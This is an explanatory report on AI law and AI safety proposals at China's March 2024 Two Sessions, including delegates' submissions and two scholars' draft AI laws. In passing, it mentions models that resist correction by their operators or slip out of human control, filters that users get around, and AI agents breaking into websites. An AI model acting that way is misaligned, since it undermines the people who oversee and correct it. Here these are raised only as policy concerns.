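# AI law and AI safety proposals at China's Two Sessions, March 2024

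## What are the Two Sessions, and what did the government say about AI in March 2024?

The Two Sessions (两会, *lianghui*) are the meetings of China's national legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), and its top political advisory body, the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), held together in Beijing every March. The premier reports to the NPC on the past year's work and sets priorities for the next, ministers take questions from the press, and several thousand delegates submit requests for new laws and policies. In March 2024 the premier, Li Qiang, announced an "AI+" initiative to spread artificial intelligence through the economy. Some delegates asked for a national AI law, or for measures against the risks of large models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. As of late 2026, China still has no national AI law.

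In 2024, the CPPCC met from 4 to 10 March and the NPC from 5 to 11 March, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *2024 年全国“两会”精神专题学习资料汇编* (2024), a set of study materials for the university's Party groups.

### Who sits in the two bodies

The current NPC began its five-year term in 2023 with 2,977 deputies from every mainland province, Hong Kong, Macau, the armed forces and other groups. More than a third are Party or government officials. The NPC is formally the highest organ of state power and can amend the constitution, fill the top state offices and pass the most important laws, but it has never voted down an item on its agenda, as NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature, notes in its *FAQs*. The journalist Peter Catterall (2024) wrote in an explainer for Hong Kong Free Press that two-thirds of the deputies belong to the Communist Party and that Party leaders settle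 most bills well before the session opens.

The NPC Standing Committee, a body of about 175 members that meets roughly every two months, does most of the lawmaking. It is a little more independent than the full NPC. It once failed to pass a bill and has quietly shelved four others, and drafts can change substantially between the first reading and the vote. NPC Observer doubts that much of this independence has survived under Xi Jinping, since the Party now insists that the committee ask for instructions on major questions.

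The first sign of an AI law would therefore normally be an entry on a legislative plan, a list of laws that officials intend to draft or review, rather than a vote in March. A lead drafter, most often a ministry under the State Council (China's cabinet), then writes the text, which can take years. The Standing Committee begins its readings, usually three, only after the text is written. Most bills that go through all three readings pass 6 to 14 months after the first.

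The CPPCC cannot make law. The Asia Society's *What to Watch at China’s Two Sessions in 2024* (2024) describes it as a United Front organisation, part of the system through which the Party manages its relations with groups outside it. It has a little over two thousand members, who are nominated and represent 34 "parties and circles", according to iChongqing's *CPPCC members submit proposals* (2022). Some are celebrities; the basketball player Yao Ming and the actor Jackie Chan have both served. Catterall judges that members' suggestions, more often than not, have little effect on national policy.

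### Bills, suggestions and proposals

English-language news tends to call members of both bodies "delegates" and anything they submit a "proposal". This blurs differences that matter a lot when judging how seriously to take a call for an AI law.

The strongest instrument is the bill (议案), which asks the legislature itself to act, nearly always by making or amending a law. The National People's Congress (2021) rules of procedure allow a short list of state organs to file one, including the State Council, the Supreme People's Court and the NPC's own committees. Deputies can file one only as a whole delegation (such as all the deputies from one province) or as a group of at least thirty. So when a newspaper reports that a deputy has called for an AI law, the deputy either joined others in filing a bill or used a weaker instrument.

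The weaker option is usually a suggestion (建议), which a single deputy can send to whichever part of the Party or state it concerns. The recipient must answer within three months, or six at the latest, and a deputy who finds the answer unsatisfactory can ask for a second one. According to CGTN's *Suggestions made by Chinese lawmakers set to be implemented* (2024), deputies made 9,235 suggestions for the 2024 session, which went to 213 organisations. Officials marked 20 of the suggestions as priorities.

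CPPCC members can submit proposals (提案) alone or with others, as can a party, a mass organisation or a committee within the CPPCC, according to the CPPCC National Committee. Government departments then process them. A proposal can ask for a law but cannot start the legislative process. In 2023 the CPPCC received 5,621 proposals and registered 4,791. It reported a "handling rate" of 99.9 percent, according to CGTN's *CPPCC handled 99.9 percent of 4,791 registered proposals in 2023* (2024). A handled proposal is one that a department has processed, whether or not it followed the advice.

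Departments can probably act more easily on proposals that fit an existing Party priority than on those that conflict with one. The CPPCC National Committee's *Meeting on handling proposals of CPPCC annual session held in Beijing* (2024) records that on 28 March 2024 Shi Taifeng, a member of the Party's Politburo and a vice-chairman of the CPPCC, told departments to combine the handling of that year's proposals with carrying out the Party leadership's decisions.

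### What happens to a bill

Deputies filed 298 bills in March 2024, 26 of them from delegations and the rest from groups of thirty or more. All but six proposed legislation, and 156 of those proposed entirely new laws. *July 2024*, an issue of NPC Observer's newsletter, gives these counts (Changhao, 2024). The total was about 36 percent below the yearly average for 2013 to 2022, and Changhao admitted having no good explanation for the drop.

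The session's Secretariat, a temporary office, first screens each bill and makes a recommendation to the Presidium, the body of around 170 members that runs the session. The Presidium can put a deputies' bill on the agenda for the full NPC to vote on, but it almost never does. NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024) found one case in 45 years where the Secretariat recommended doing so. That 1993 bill, from the Guangdong delegation, was about preparing for the return of Hong Kong and was not strictly legislation.

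One reason for this is that organisers fix the agenda ahead of time, and one former Standing Committee official wrote that new bills could bring in "uncertain and uncontrollable factors". The other is that many bills are not ready for a vote. Deputies do not have to attach the text of the law they want, and in 2021, the last year with data, only 51.8 percent of bills included a draft text.

Instead, the Presidium refers each bill to one of the NPC's ten special committees, according to subject. Over the next four to six months, the committee sends the bill to the ministries, Party bodies and other organisations with a stake in it, collects their opinions and talks to the sponsors. In October or December, it reports to the Standing Committee with a summary of the bill, the replies and a recommendation. At best, the committee can report that the legislature has already passed a law on the subject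 that year and used some of the bill's ideas. If a law is on a plan but unfinished, the committee usually tells the drafters to study the bill and finish faster. If it is not on a plan, the committee may recommend adding it at some point, or may decide that existing rules are enough.

In 2023, the deputy Fang Lan and her co-sponsors filed a bill for an Artificial Intelligence Law, citing problems of safety, ethics and privacy. It went to the Education, Science, Culture and Public Health Committee, and Changhao (2024) summarised the committee's answer in *January 2024*. The committee said that State Council agencies were doing preliminary research, particularly on privacy and liability for harm. It promised to urge them to draft faster, so that an AI law could enter an annual legislative plan "when the conditions are ripe". This phrase is friendly but standard, and a bill for a plant protection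 law got practically the same answer in the same batch of reports.

The NPC and its Standing Committee have not acted directly on a deputies' legislative bill in four decades, but the bills have indirect effects. Xing Binwen, a law professor at Jilin University whose work NPC Observer summarises, identified several from committee reports on 10,072 bills from 1983 to 2015. Bills can get a subject onto a legislative plan, as happened with the consumer protection law of 1993. They also require slow drafters to report publicly on their progress every year. And they can shape the content of a government draft, though outsiders can hardly measure how much because the NPC does not publish the bills.

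How long this takes varies widely. A 2021 bill on protecting the fertile "black soil" of the north-east led a committee to write and submit a draft law within the year. In 2002, a committee told deputies who wanted a household registration law that the existing regulations no longer met practical needs, but the project didn't get a formal place on a five-year plan until 2023. Almost 60 percent of the legislative bills in 2024 were about projects already on the legislature's current plans.

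### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In the bilingual text of the 2024 government work report, the translators rendered 安全生产 as "workplace safety" and 国家安全 as "national security". The word is even broader when applied to AI, where a speaker who asks for *anquan* may mean protecting networks and data, keeping forbidden content out of a chatbot's answers, or making sure that people stay in control of very capable systems. Often only the details of the request show which meaning is intended.

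The rules in force by March 2024 mostly covered the first two. China had regulations on recommendation algorithms (from March 2022), on "deep synthesis", meaning media that AI generates or alters (from January 2023), and on generative AI services open to the public (from August 2023). On 29 February 2024 a standards body, Technical Committee 260, completed the detailed *anquan* requirements for generative AI.

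That last document gives a fair idea of what the word meant to regulators at the time. *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, summarised it. Providers have to check at least 4,000 samples of their training data and find 96 percent compliant. They also have to test the model's output on at least 1,000 questions, with a pass mark of 90 percent. The document covers risks including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations and unreliable answers in sensitive areas such as psychological counselling. The tests did not cover loss of human control or help with biological weapons, the dangers that most worry researchers on advanced AI.

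### The AI+ announcement

Li Qiang delivered his first government work report on 5 March 2024. Xinhua published a one-sentence news item, *China to launch AI Plus initiative* (2024), that morning. The report also covers the initiative in one sentence. In the bilingual text of *Report on the Work of the Government* (Li, 2024), the government undertakes to step up research on big data and AI and their application, to "launch an AI Plus initiative" (开展"人工智能+"行动), and to build internationally competitive clusters of digital industry. The sentence does not define the initiative, set a target, budget or deadline, or name a ministry to run it.

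The sentence falls under the government's first task for 2024, to modernise industry and develop "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力), Xi Jinping's term for growth that comes from innovation and higher productivity rather than from adding labour and capital. Li first covered supply chains, then emerging and future industries, listing hydrogen power, new drugs, commercial spaceflight, quantum technology and the life sciences. AI appears separately, in the later passage on the digital economy, alongside digitalising factories, the "Industrial Internet", smart cities, help for small firms and a national computing network. The "+" recalls "Internet Plus", a 2015 campaign to bring the internet into traditional industries.

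So Li presented AI as something for the rest of the economy to use. Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter that the work report emphasized AI more than in earlier years, but did not mention large models, artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work) or fundamental AI research. The report also did not directly address AI safety. This omission may mean little, since the report also has to cover grain harvests, pensions and school buildings. But the government uses the report to rank its priorities for the year, and the risks of advanced AI were not among them. Delegates later interpreted the new slogan in quite different ways, and some saw it as an opening for legislation.

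### Wang Yi on control, Li Qiang on leeway

Two days later the foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke about AI in much more cautious terms. At his press conference on 7 March he said that development and security deserved equal emphasis and that one should check the brakes before setting off. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi on Global AI Governance* (2024) gives the three principles he wanted to "ensure". The first is that AI be a force for good, in line with ethics and international law. The second is safety: AI should always remain under human control, its workings should become easier to interpret and predict, and there should be plans for assessing and controlling its risks. The third is fairness, with an international AI institution under the United Nations in which all countries take part on equal terms. (The "security" and the "safety" in this English text are both *anquan*.)

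This is far closer to what AI safety researchers mean by "safety" than anything in the work report, and Concordia AI considered the choice of safety as the second principle a strong signal of government attention. But Wang, the foreign minister, was answering a question about global governance. He then attacked the American "small yard, high fence" policy, which restricts China's access to advanced technology, and announced a Chinese draft resolution at the UN on helping other countries build up their AI capacity. His ministry does not regulate Chinese AI companies, and his remarks put no new duty on them.

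Li Qiang discussed AI again on 13 March, two days after the NPC closed, while touring technology sites in Beijing. At the offices of Baidu, a search company and one of China's main developers of large models, he called for "a more relaxed environment" for the AI industry. He also visited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. Xinhua's *Chinese premier stresses deep integration of sci-tech, industrial innovation* (2024) reported that at a symposium the same day he asked for "inclusive and prudential supervision", as long as the bottom line of safety held.

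Li's word for the bottom line was again *anquan*. Frank Chen's *As China plays catch-up in AI advancements, Premier Li vows more leeway*, in the *South China Morning Post*, translated it as "security" instead of "safety", and added that Li wanted to leave new technologies room for trial and error. Li did not explain how he would do that, or where the bottom line lay, which is what a company or regulator would most need to know. On the same day, the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act, so China and the EU could be seen as leaning in different directions.

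Concordia AI concluded that the Two Sessions had sent "a mixed signal". AI+ looked like a programme for applications, and the meetings gave no strong direction on fundamental research or safety. But the premier had visited large-model developers, as had the head of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, who went to Baidu and the start-ups Baichuan and Zhipu on 2 March. These visits suggested real interest in the most advanced systems. The Standing Committee's work report did not mention work on an AI law in 2024.

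The statements can fairly be called "mixed", but they fit together better when separated by audience. China spoke to foreign governments about human control of AI and UN institutions, and to its own officials and companies about adopting AI and regulating it lightly, above a minimum standard that nobody described. A government can consistently hold both positions, but only the domestic message included any instruction to act, and it asked regulators to be tolerant.

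### What became of AI+

The single sentence of 2024 had grown into a large programme by March 2025, when Li promised in his work report to continue AI+ and to support the wide application of large models, along with AI phones and computers, intelligent robots and other devices. It was the first time the term "large model" had appeared in a government work report, as Robin Li (李彦宏) noted approvingly in *紧抓AI智能体爆发元年机遇 推动新质生产力加快发展*. Robin Li founded Baidu, which stood to gain.

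The State Council gave the details in August 2025, in its opinions on carrying out the AI+ initiative. ("Opinions", 意见, are policy instructions to ministries and local governments and do not have the force of a statute.) They cover six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. They also add the numbers that Li had left out, as headline targets for how widely people and firms use AI. New kinds of smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, are to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 China is to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

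The emphasis has stayed on industry since then. In the March 2026 work report (reprinted by the National Bureau of Statistics, 2026), Li named embodied AI (AI that operates robots and other machines) as one of the industries of the future, alongside quantum technology, brain–computer interfaces and 6G. When he toured Beijing again that May, he called for integrating AI deeply with advanced manufacturing, as Zou reported for Xinhua in *Li Qiang Stresses During Beijing Inspection*.

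## What did delegates propose on AI law and AI safety?

The full texts of most submissions from March 2024 are not public. Outsiders know them from interviews, some given before the delegates had filed anything, and from short summaries of NPC bills in committee reports at the end of the year. *Two Sessions on AI*, Yu's survey for the newsletter ChinaTalk, compiles the main AI proposals from Chinese media coverage. Delegates choose what to tell reporters, and translators choose the English words, so fine points of wording are unreliable. This is a particular problem with Zhou Hongyi, a security executive whose proposal reads quite differently in two English accounts.

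### Requests for a law

Fang Yan and other NPC deputies filed a bill for an Artificial Intelligence Law to regulate how people develop and apply AI and, above all, to protect state secrets and prevent espionage that uses AI. This description comes from *February 2025* (Changhao, 2025), which cites the year-end report of the committee that handled the bill. The committee replied that a ministry was already drafting such a law. The bill may not have included a draft text.

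State secrets are relevant to an AI law because a worker who pastes a confidential document into a chatbot sends the text to the company that runs it. Samsung's engineers did this with source code and meeting records in 2023, and the company had three such leaks in under a month, according to the magazine of the cybersecurity company QiAnXin (2024). The same issue reported that the NPC Standing Committee had revised the state secrets law on 27 February, a week before the session, which may be why deputies were thinking about the subject. The 2023 bill from Fang Lan and her co-sponsors had instead cited safety, ethics and privacy as reasons for an AI law.

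Min Weidong, an NPC deputy and computer scientist at Nanchang University, raised a broader range of concerns in a Xinhua round-up of six delegates, which Nanhai Today ran as *如何抢抓人工智能发展机遇* (2024). He asked who is responsible when a drone or self-driving car has an accident, how to stop leaks of personal information, and how to prevent biased data from producing biased decisions. He also saw a risk of monopoly because an AI platform improves as it takes in more data and its users find it hard to leave. He wanted the authorities to write laws and ethical norms that set limits and duties for AI and its algorithms. He also wanted researchers to turn the "black box" of current systems into a "grey box" that people could understand and control better. This is close to what AI safety researchers call interpretability, though Min proposed it as a research task for universities and industry, not as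 a legal requirement.

Other delegates asked for less. Lou Xiangping, who heads China Mobile's Henan branch, proposed holding the providers of chatbots and similar services accountable when something goes wrong, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Two sessions’ 2024* (2024). Zhang Yi, a CPPCC member and senior partner at the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, submitted a proposal on improving AI regulation but also warned against too much of it. He wanted the law to define clearly what is illegal and otherwise leave companies free to try new things, so his support for regulation was not support for a large new statute. Of these four requests, only the Fang Yan bill clearly sought a single AI law.

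### Zhou Hongyi's three kinds of risk

Zhou Hongyi, a CPPCC member and the founder of the cybersecurity company 360 Security Group (also called Qihoo 360), brought three proposals to the 2024 session. They covered public infrastructure for digital security, industrial uses of large models, and the security of general-purpose large models, according to China Daily's *Biz leaders offer thoughts on China's future at two sessions* (2024).

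In the last of these, Zhou sorted the risks into technical, content and human security. In Yu's summary, technical security covers problems that come from the model technology itself, including the security of networks, data and generated content. Content security covers the control of large models and their misuse, including malicious use. Human security covers the powerful capabilities of "strong artificial intelligence" and whether people can control it. The labels are a little confusing, because a chatbot's harmful answer seems to belong under technical security, and a criminal's use of the chatbot under content security.

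Yu reads the human security category as a warning that AI could pose an existential threat to humanity. There is some basis for this, since arguments that AI could cause human extinction usually start from a very capable system that people cannot control, and Zhou did name controllability as a concern. But his comments to China Daily during the session were different. *Adviser urges focus on AI security* (Cui, 2024) lists his three areas as technology, content and "ethics". His examples there were deepfakes used for fraud, and AI used as a weapon to sabotage a country's political and national security systems. In both examples, people use AI against other people, and the AI works as its users intend.

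Zhou's reasons for acting early were also mostly national. According to Yu's summary, he called the development of large models a contest of national destiny. *《中国日报》等刊发全国政协委员周鸿祎两会采访*, a digest of his interviews posted by his company, 360, adds that China should take model security seriously now to avoid restrictions in future international competition. "Existential threat" therefore looks too strong. Zhou included loss of control on his list, which the premier's work report did not, but none of his proposals specifically addressed it.

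Zhou did make a fairly concrete request, that China draft security standards for large models and carry out security evaluations so that others could not misuse or exploit the models. But the request is hard to judge, because China already had the new requirements for generative AI services and Zhou didn't explain in his reported remarks what further standards should test. More tests for forbidden content would have added little, but new tests for whether a model helps with weapons or resists correction by its operators would have filled a gap in the rules.

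Zhou also wanted developers to build security into large models from the start. He said it was "no longer viable" to treat security modules as "external add-ons". An add-on might be a filter that screens users' questions and the model's answers. The model behind the filter keeps all its abilities, so anyone who gets around the filter can use them. To build security in, developers could, for instance, choose the training data carefully or train the model to refuse certain requests. This advice is sensible, but training a model to refuse is also unreliable, so a careful developer would want the filter as well.

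Finally, he suggested that the government and state-owned enterprises work with companies that have "AI + security" capabilities. That description fits 360 very well.

### Qi Xiangdong's plan for subsidies

Qi Xiangdong, another CPPCC member, chairs QiAnXin, a rival that spun out of 360. His proposal was titled *创新发展"AI+安全"护航中国式现代化*, roughly "Develop 'AI + security' through innovation to safeguard Chinese-style modernisation". He argued that AI could worsen many existing threats, from cyberattacks to military threats, and upset the balance between countries' ability to attack and to defend.

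According to Yu, Qi wanted the state to organise joint research into "AI + security" technology based on real attacks and defence, encourage industries to adopt the resulting products, and train more people who understand both fields. The model for encouraging adoption was China's support for electric cars. It would include special funds, plus government money, cheap loans or research grants for companies that develop "AI + security" products.

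The phrase "AI + security" covers both protecting AI systems from attack or misuse and using AI to protect ordinary computer networks, for example by sorting through security alerts faster than human staff can. QiAnXin sold products for both, but it presented an alert-sorting tool as its main example. A subsidy for "AI + security" could therefore go largely to better network defence, which is worth having but does little to make large models safer.

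### Advice from people who sell security

One objection to both proposals is that Zhou and Qi sell what they recommend. Yu calls Zhou's advice about state firms "perhaps" self-serving. The evidence of self-interest is clearer for Qi. The cover of QiAnXin's March 2024 magazine carries his proposal alongside the launch of QAX-GPT, the company's AI "security robot". The editorial discusses the proposal and then the product, which went on sale on 20 March. The company says QAX-GPT assesses alerts more than 60 times as fast as people do. The editorial ends with the advice that now is the time for readers to plan their "AI + security" investment.

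Still, the two men could be right about the danger and also profit from it. QiAnXin's magazine describes a February 2024 experiment in which computer scientists at the University of Illinois showed that AI agents could break into vulnerable websites without human guidance or prior knowledge of the flaws. People who defend networks for a living are well placed to see such a threat early. It seems fairer to judge each measure by whether it would still be a good idea if another company got the money.

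Evaluation standards do well by this test. They apply to every developer and are useful whoever proposed them, provided that the companies selling the remedies don't also decide who passes. Subsidies are harder to defend, though there is an argument for them. An organisation with poor security also exposes its customers and partners, so it may spend less on protection than is good for everyone. Zhou made a related point in support of his proposal on digital security infrastructure. He told Xinhua that small organisations lagged behind large ones and that the gap between regions was growing every year, so he wanted national, industry and city platforms to provide "security as a service". This is a decent case for cheap shared services, but a weaker one for grants to companies that make security products. The weakest measure is steering state firms towards companies that combine AI and security,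 because neither man is reported to have given evidence that such companies protect their clients better than separate specialists do.

Self-interest may also have affected which risks got attention. Both men talked mostly about attackers, and a security company has much more to sell against attackers than against a model that its own developer cannot control.

### What most delegates asked for

Requests about safety were a small part of what delegates said about AI in 2024. Of the six delegates in the Xinhua round-up, Min focused mainly on governance, and Zhou discussed both digital security and the promise of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The other four talked about standards for AI phones, data storage, computing centres and education.

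Much of the wider discussion was about catching up with the United States. Cao Peng, a CPPCC member who chairs the technology committee of the online retailer JD.com, wanted the government to encourage the use of Chinese-made chips. Zhang Yunquan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also a CPPCC member, complained that a "battle among hundreds of models" had scattered the country's limited computing power, and asked the state to concentrate it on a "sovereign" large model. Zhou Yuan, the founder of the question-and-answer site Zhihu, told reporters that Chinese made up less than 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's training data, compared with more than 92.6 percent for English. He proposed common standards for labelling data and a better system for trading it.

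Lei Jun, an NPC deputy and the head of the electronics company Xiaomi, made the best-known request on talent. He wanted AI classes in compulsory schooling and more AI degrees at universities. Shanghai Daily's *Policymakers make AI development proposals at Two Sessions* reports that he also asked for standards for smart and autonomous driving, the one safety matter he raised. Xiaomi was moving into carmaking at the time.

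Delegates commonly asked for help for their own fields. Feng Dan, who leads the computer science school at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, wanted investment in AI data storage and a working group to set standards for it. The mayor of Hefei, a city with a large AI industry, hoped for more national support for computing power and data-labelling centres. Cao offered JD.com's use of domestic chips as an example for others. Zhou and Qi had a conflict of interest, but they behaved much as other delegates did.

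Zhou devoted one proposal to spreading large models through industry. He thought China needed more time to match American general-purpose models but could do well in specialised applications, and he called 2024 the first year of that effort. He wanted government bodies and state firms to open up more of their work to AI through "small incisions with deep penetration", meaning narrow tasks done thoroughly. He said companies should first organise their internal knowledge, then train models on it and connect those models to the software and processes they already use. According to Lv (2024), in *Xiaomi's Lei Jun, Other Tech Bosses Submit AI Proposals*, Zhou said some specialised fields did not need models with over 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training), since a little over 10 billion was enough.

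Liu Qingfeng, an NPC deputy and the chairman of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, disagreed with this focus on applications. He wanted a national plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would build on the 2017 AI development plan. China Daily's *Deputy calls for national plan for AGI development in the country* (2024) lists what it should cover: computing power, data sharing, evaluation standards, long-term research, talent, legal frameworks and ethics. Yu adds that Liu wanted special research projects on AGI's ethical questions. The most ambitious development plan of the session therefore included law and ethics, but as two items in a programme meant to catch up with the United States. Liu estimated that iFlytek's model could reach the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, within six months. He thought GPT-5 might widen the gap to more than a year, and that China could close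 it in one to two years if it organised its resources well.

China Daily explained AGI to readers as AI that can do several different tasks, such as writing essays, finding bugs in programs and making business plans. A good chatbot could already do all of that in 2024, so a "national AGI plan" in this sense may be little more than a plan for better large models. Zhou's talk of risks from "general" AI may likewise refer to such models.

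### How the requests changed from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, some delegates were much bolder about AGI. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* reports that Zhu Songchun, a CPPCC member who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compared AGI's influence to that of the atomic bomb. He asked the state to treat AGI like "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era programme that produced China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. In 2024 Zhang Yunquan used the same comparison for his sovereign model, which was a nearer and more commercial goal. Yu found that by then most delegates regarded AGI as distant from China's economic reality.

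Law and security had come up in 2023 too. Kou Gang, a professor and CPPCC member, wanted faster revision of internet laws and clear legal "red lines" for generative AI, and he wanted platforms to monitor AI content. Lian Yuming, another CPPCC member, asked for better legal protection of data rights and told people not to worry about AI replacing them. Qi was already warning that ChatGPT could turn people who cannot code into hackers. Zhou's reported proposal focused on speeding up AI development. He wanted large technology companies and research institutes to form a Chinese "Microsoft + OpenAI", and he wanted several national open-source projects for large models. He added his call for security standards in 2024.

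Security was no longer at the centre of Zhou's message in 2025, when his main request to regulators was for leniency. In March, two months after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek drew international attention with a cheap and capable open model, China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025) reported that he wanted regulators to tolerate a moderate amount of "hallucination", which is when a model states false things as fact, and to let companies correct ordinary mistakes themselves. He feared that too much insistence on accuracy would limit creativity. This doesn't strictly conflict with what he said in 2024, since a model can be inaccurate without being insecure, and he continued to discuss security.

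Other delegates, by contrast, wanted stricter rules in 2025, though only on a few issues. Fu, a reporter for the Financial Associated Press, counted nearly ten who had raised AI-generated falsehoods, fraud or infringement. Lei Jun asked for faster legislation against the misuse of face-swapping and voice imitation. Li Dongsheng, an NPC deputy and the founder of the electronics company TCL, wanted clear penalties for providers that fail to label AI-generated content. Qi called for mandatory security requirements for large models. In support, he said that nearly 90 percent of the servers on which organisations ran their own copies of DeepSeek had no security measures, and that his team had found a serious flaw in DeepSeek that exposed private data. Mandatory rules would bring QiAnXin customers, but they would also put a duty on developers, which his 2024 subsidy plan had not.

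Qi also changed his mind about the remedy. In 2023 he preferred "human + machine" to "defeating AI with AI", because he thought the people on both sides decide the outcome of any cyberattack. By March 2026 he was telling China Electronics News (2026) that using AI to fight AI was one of three keys to balancing innovation and security, along with clear compliance rules and protection throughout an AI system's life.

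Zhou had expressed a similar view in an August 2024 interview with China Daily (2024), saying that traditional security methods could not cope with AI-enhanced attacks. At the 2026 session he presented a "six forces model" for the AI industry, covering electricity, computing power, intelligence, talent, security and productivity. According to Ma (2026), in *Framework for AI expansion mooted*, he asked for public platforms where small firms could build AI agents cheaply. He also warned that "hacker agents" had turned cyber conflict into an unequal fight between humans and machines. This threat was more plausible in 2026 than two years earlier. He wanted the state to support companies with both security and AI capabilities in making defensive agents for critical infrastructure. This request for support for companies like his own was the one he carried over almost unchanged from 2024. Ma's account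 contains no call for evaluation standards and no mention of whether people can control very capable AI.

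## What would the scholars' draft AI laws have required?

The delegates who wanted an AI law in March 2024 said little in public about what it should contain, but two groups of legal scholars published complete drafts.

Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, led the older project, the "Model Law". Version 1.0 appeared on 15 August 2023, two months after the State Council announced that it was working on an AI law, according to AI Safety in China. Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023) records an update that September. Version 2.0 followed on 16 April 2024. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that the drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation.

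The other text, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, came out on 16 March 2024, five days after the NPC closed. The group's leader was Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law and a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Her co-drafters came from five other universities and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute.

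Neither text was an official bill. The government had not published the draft it was preparing, so foreign readers curious about "China's AI law" mostly had the scholars' versions to read. Some descriptions made these sound official. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, introduced its translation of Zhang and colleagues as "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law". AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the same text as proposed but not yet enacted, under the title *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*. Truyo, a software vendor, compared version 2.0 of the Model Law with the EU's AI Act as if both were laws in progress. Webster and Zhou, in *Forum*, were more careful, calling the connection between the CASS text and any eventual law uncertain.

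### The CASS Model Law

The main idea of version 1.0, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) gives in English, is a "negative list". China already used such lists for foreign investment, naming the activities that need permission and leaving the rest open. Under Articles 23 and 24, anyone who wants to develop or offer an AI product on the list needs a licence first. Providers of other AI products only have to register, within ten working days of launch.

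The draft leaves the list to a new regulator, the National AI Office, which would also issue licences, organise standards and investigate violations. In deciding what to list, the office would consider how important a system is to the economy and society, and how much damage would follow if someone attacked, tampered with or misused it. This test suits harm caused by hackers and criminals better than harm from a model that makes its own mistakes or slips out of its developer's control. Other articles partly make up for this. Article 4 requires that humans can always supervise and control AI, and Article 50 requires providers of listed systems to make sure that people can step in and take over at any time.

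A single office would give companies one place to apply and let the state pool scarce technical expertise. It would also hold a lot of power, because companies could not know how strict the law was until the office published the list, which it would have to do at least six months before the law took effect. The text was still rough in places. For example, the article that sets penalties for unlicensed development cites Article 32, which is about answering questions from the public, instead of Article 24, which contains the ban.

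According to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), version 2.0 kept the negative list but separated licensing from registration more clearly, so that companies outside the list would not face excessive compliance burdens. The summary of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) also includes open source and intellectual property among its main subjects, whereas version 1.0 mentioned open source only in an article encouraging platforms and communities. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* also has a negative list.

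### The Zhang draft

Zhang and colleagues' draft has no negative list and puts most of its extra duties on "critical AI". Article 50 defines this as AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant effect on people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above an unspecified level of computing power, parameters and use. (A foundation model is a large model on which other developers build products.) Further laws or regulations could add other cases.

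Regulators would decide which systems are critical, and the provider of a critical system would then have seven working days to register on a national platform under Article 53. Article 54 would require developers and providers to assess the system's security at least once a year, fix any problems and report to the regulator. They could do the assessment themselves or hire someone else. Companies that assess their own systems have an incentive to be lenient. Article 62 also provides for random official inspections and tests, but how well these worked as a check would depend on how often officials carried them out and how good the tests were.

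Under Article 59, existing departments would each supervise AI in their own field, with a coordination mechanism above them and no new agency. This works fairly well for a medical device or a self-driving car, where a department already knows the subject. But a large model that gives medical, legal and financial advice would fall to several departments at once, and each might leave the hardest questions to the others.

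Article 77 comes closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers. It would require developers of general AI to ensure that it is safe and trustworthy through "value alignment and other technical means", assess its safety regularly and send the results to the regulator. Value alignment means shaping a system's behaviour to fit human values and intentions. Version 1.0 of the Model Law has no such requirement.

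How widely Article 77 applies depends on Article 94, which defines general AI as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" that people can apply in multiple fields. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is often translated as "artificial general intelligence", but the definition does not compare the system with a human. As with Liu Qingfeng's AGI plan, the term may cover the large models of 2024. If so, Article 77 can be read as a duty on the makers of those models, which makes it more useful than a rule for systems in the distant future. But no known technique could "ensure" safety in 2024, and the article does not set a test, a pass mark or a date for the first report, so regulators would have had to supply nearly all of the substance.

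Article 24 would let a developer train a model on other people's copyrighted data without permission or payment if the use differs from the data's original purpose, does not interfere with its normal use and does not unreasonably harm the owner. These conditions are open to dispute. For example, a news publisher might argue that a chatbot that summarises the news harms it unreasonably. The developer would also have to mark the source of the data conspicuously, which could be difficult for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

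AI Safety in China judged that the Zhang draft favoured development more than the CASS draft and put fewer burdens on companies. The Zhang draft does give more space to promoting AI, with 18 articles on computing power, data, tax credits, training and other measures, compared with eight in version 1.0 of the Model Law. However, its penalties are no softer. Both texts allow fines for serious violations of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or a percentage of the previous year's turnover, which is up to 5 percent in the Zhang draft and 4 percent in the CASS one.

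### An example: releasing a very large model

Under version 1.0 of the Model Law, in DigiChina's translation, a Chinese company that wanted to build a chatbot model larger than any on the market and sell access to it would first need to check whether such models were on the negative list.

If they are, the company needs a licence before it starts work, because Article 24 covers research and development as well as release. The person in charge must be a Chinese citizen. The company must also employ specialists in safety and human supervision, have an ethics review system and prepare for emergencies. The office has 45 days to decide after it accepts the application and can take ten more. If a later improvement changes the model's risks, the company has to apply again, which could seriously slow a company that updates its model every few months.

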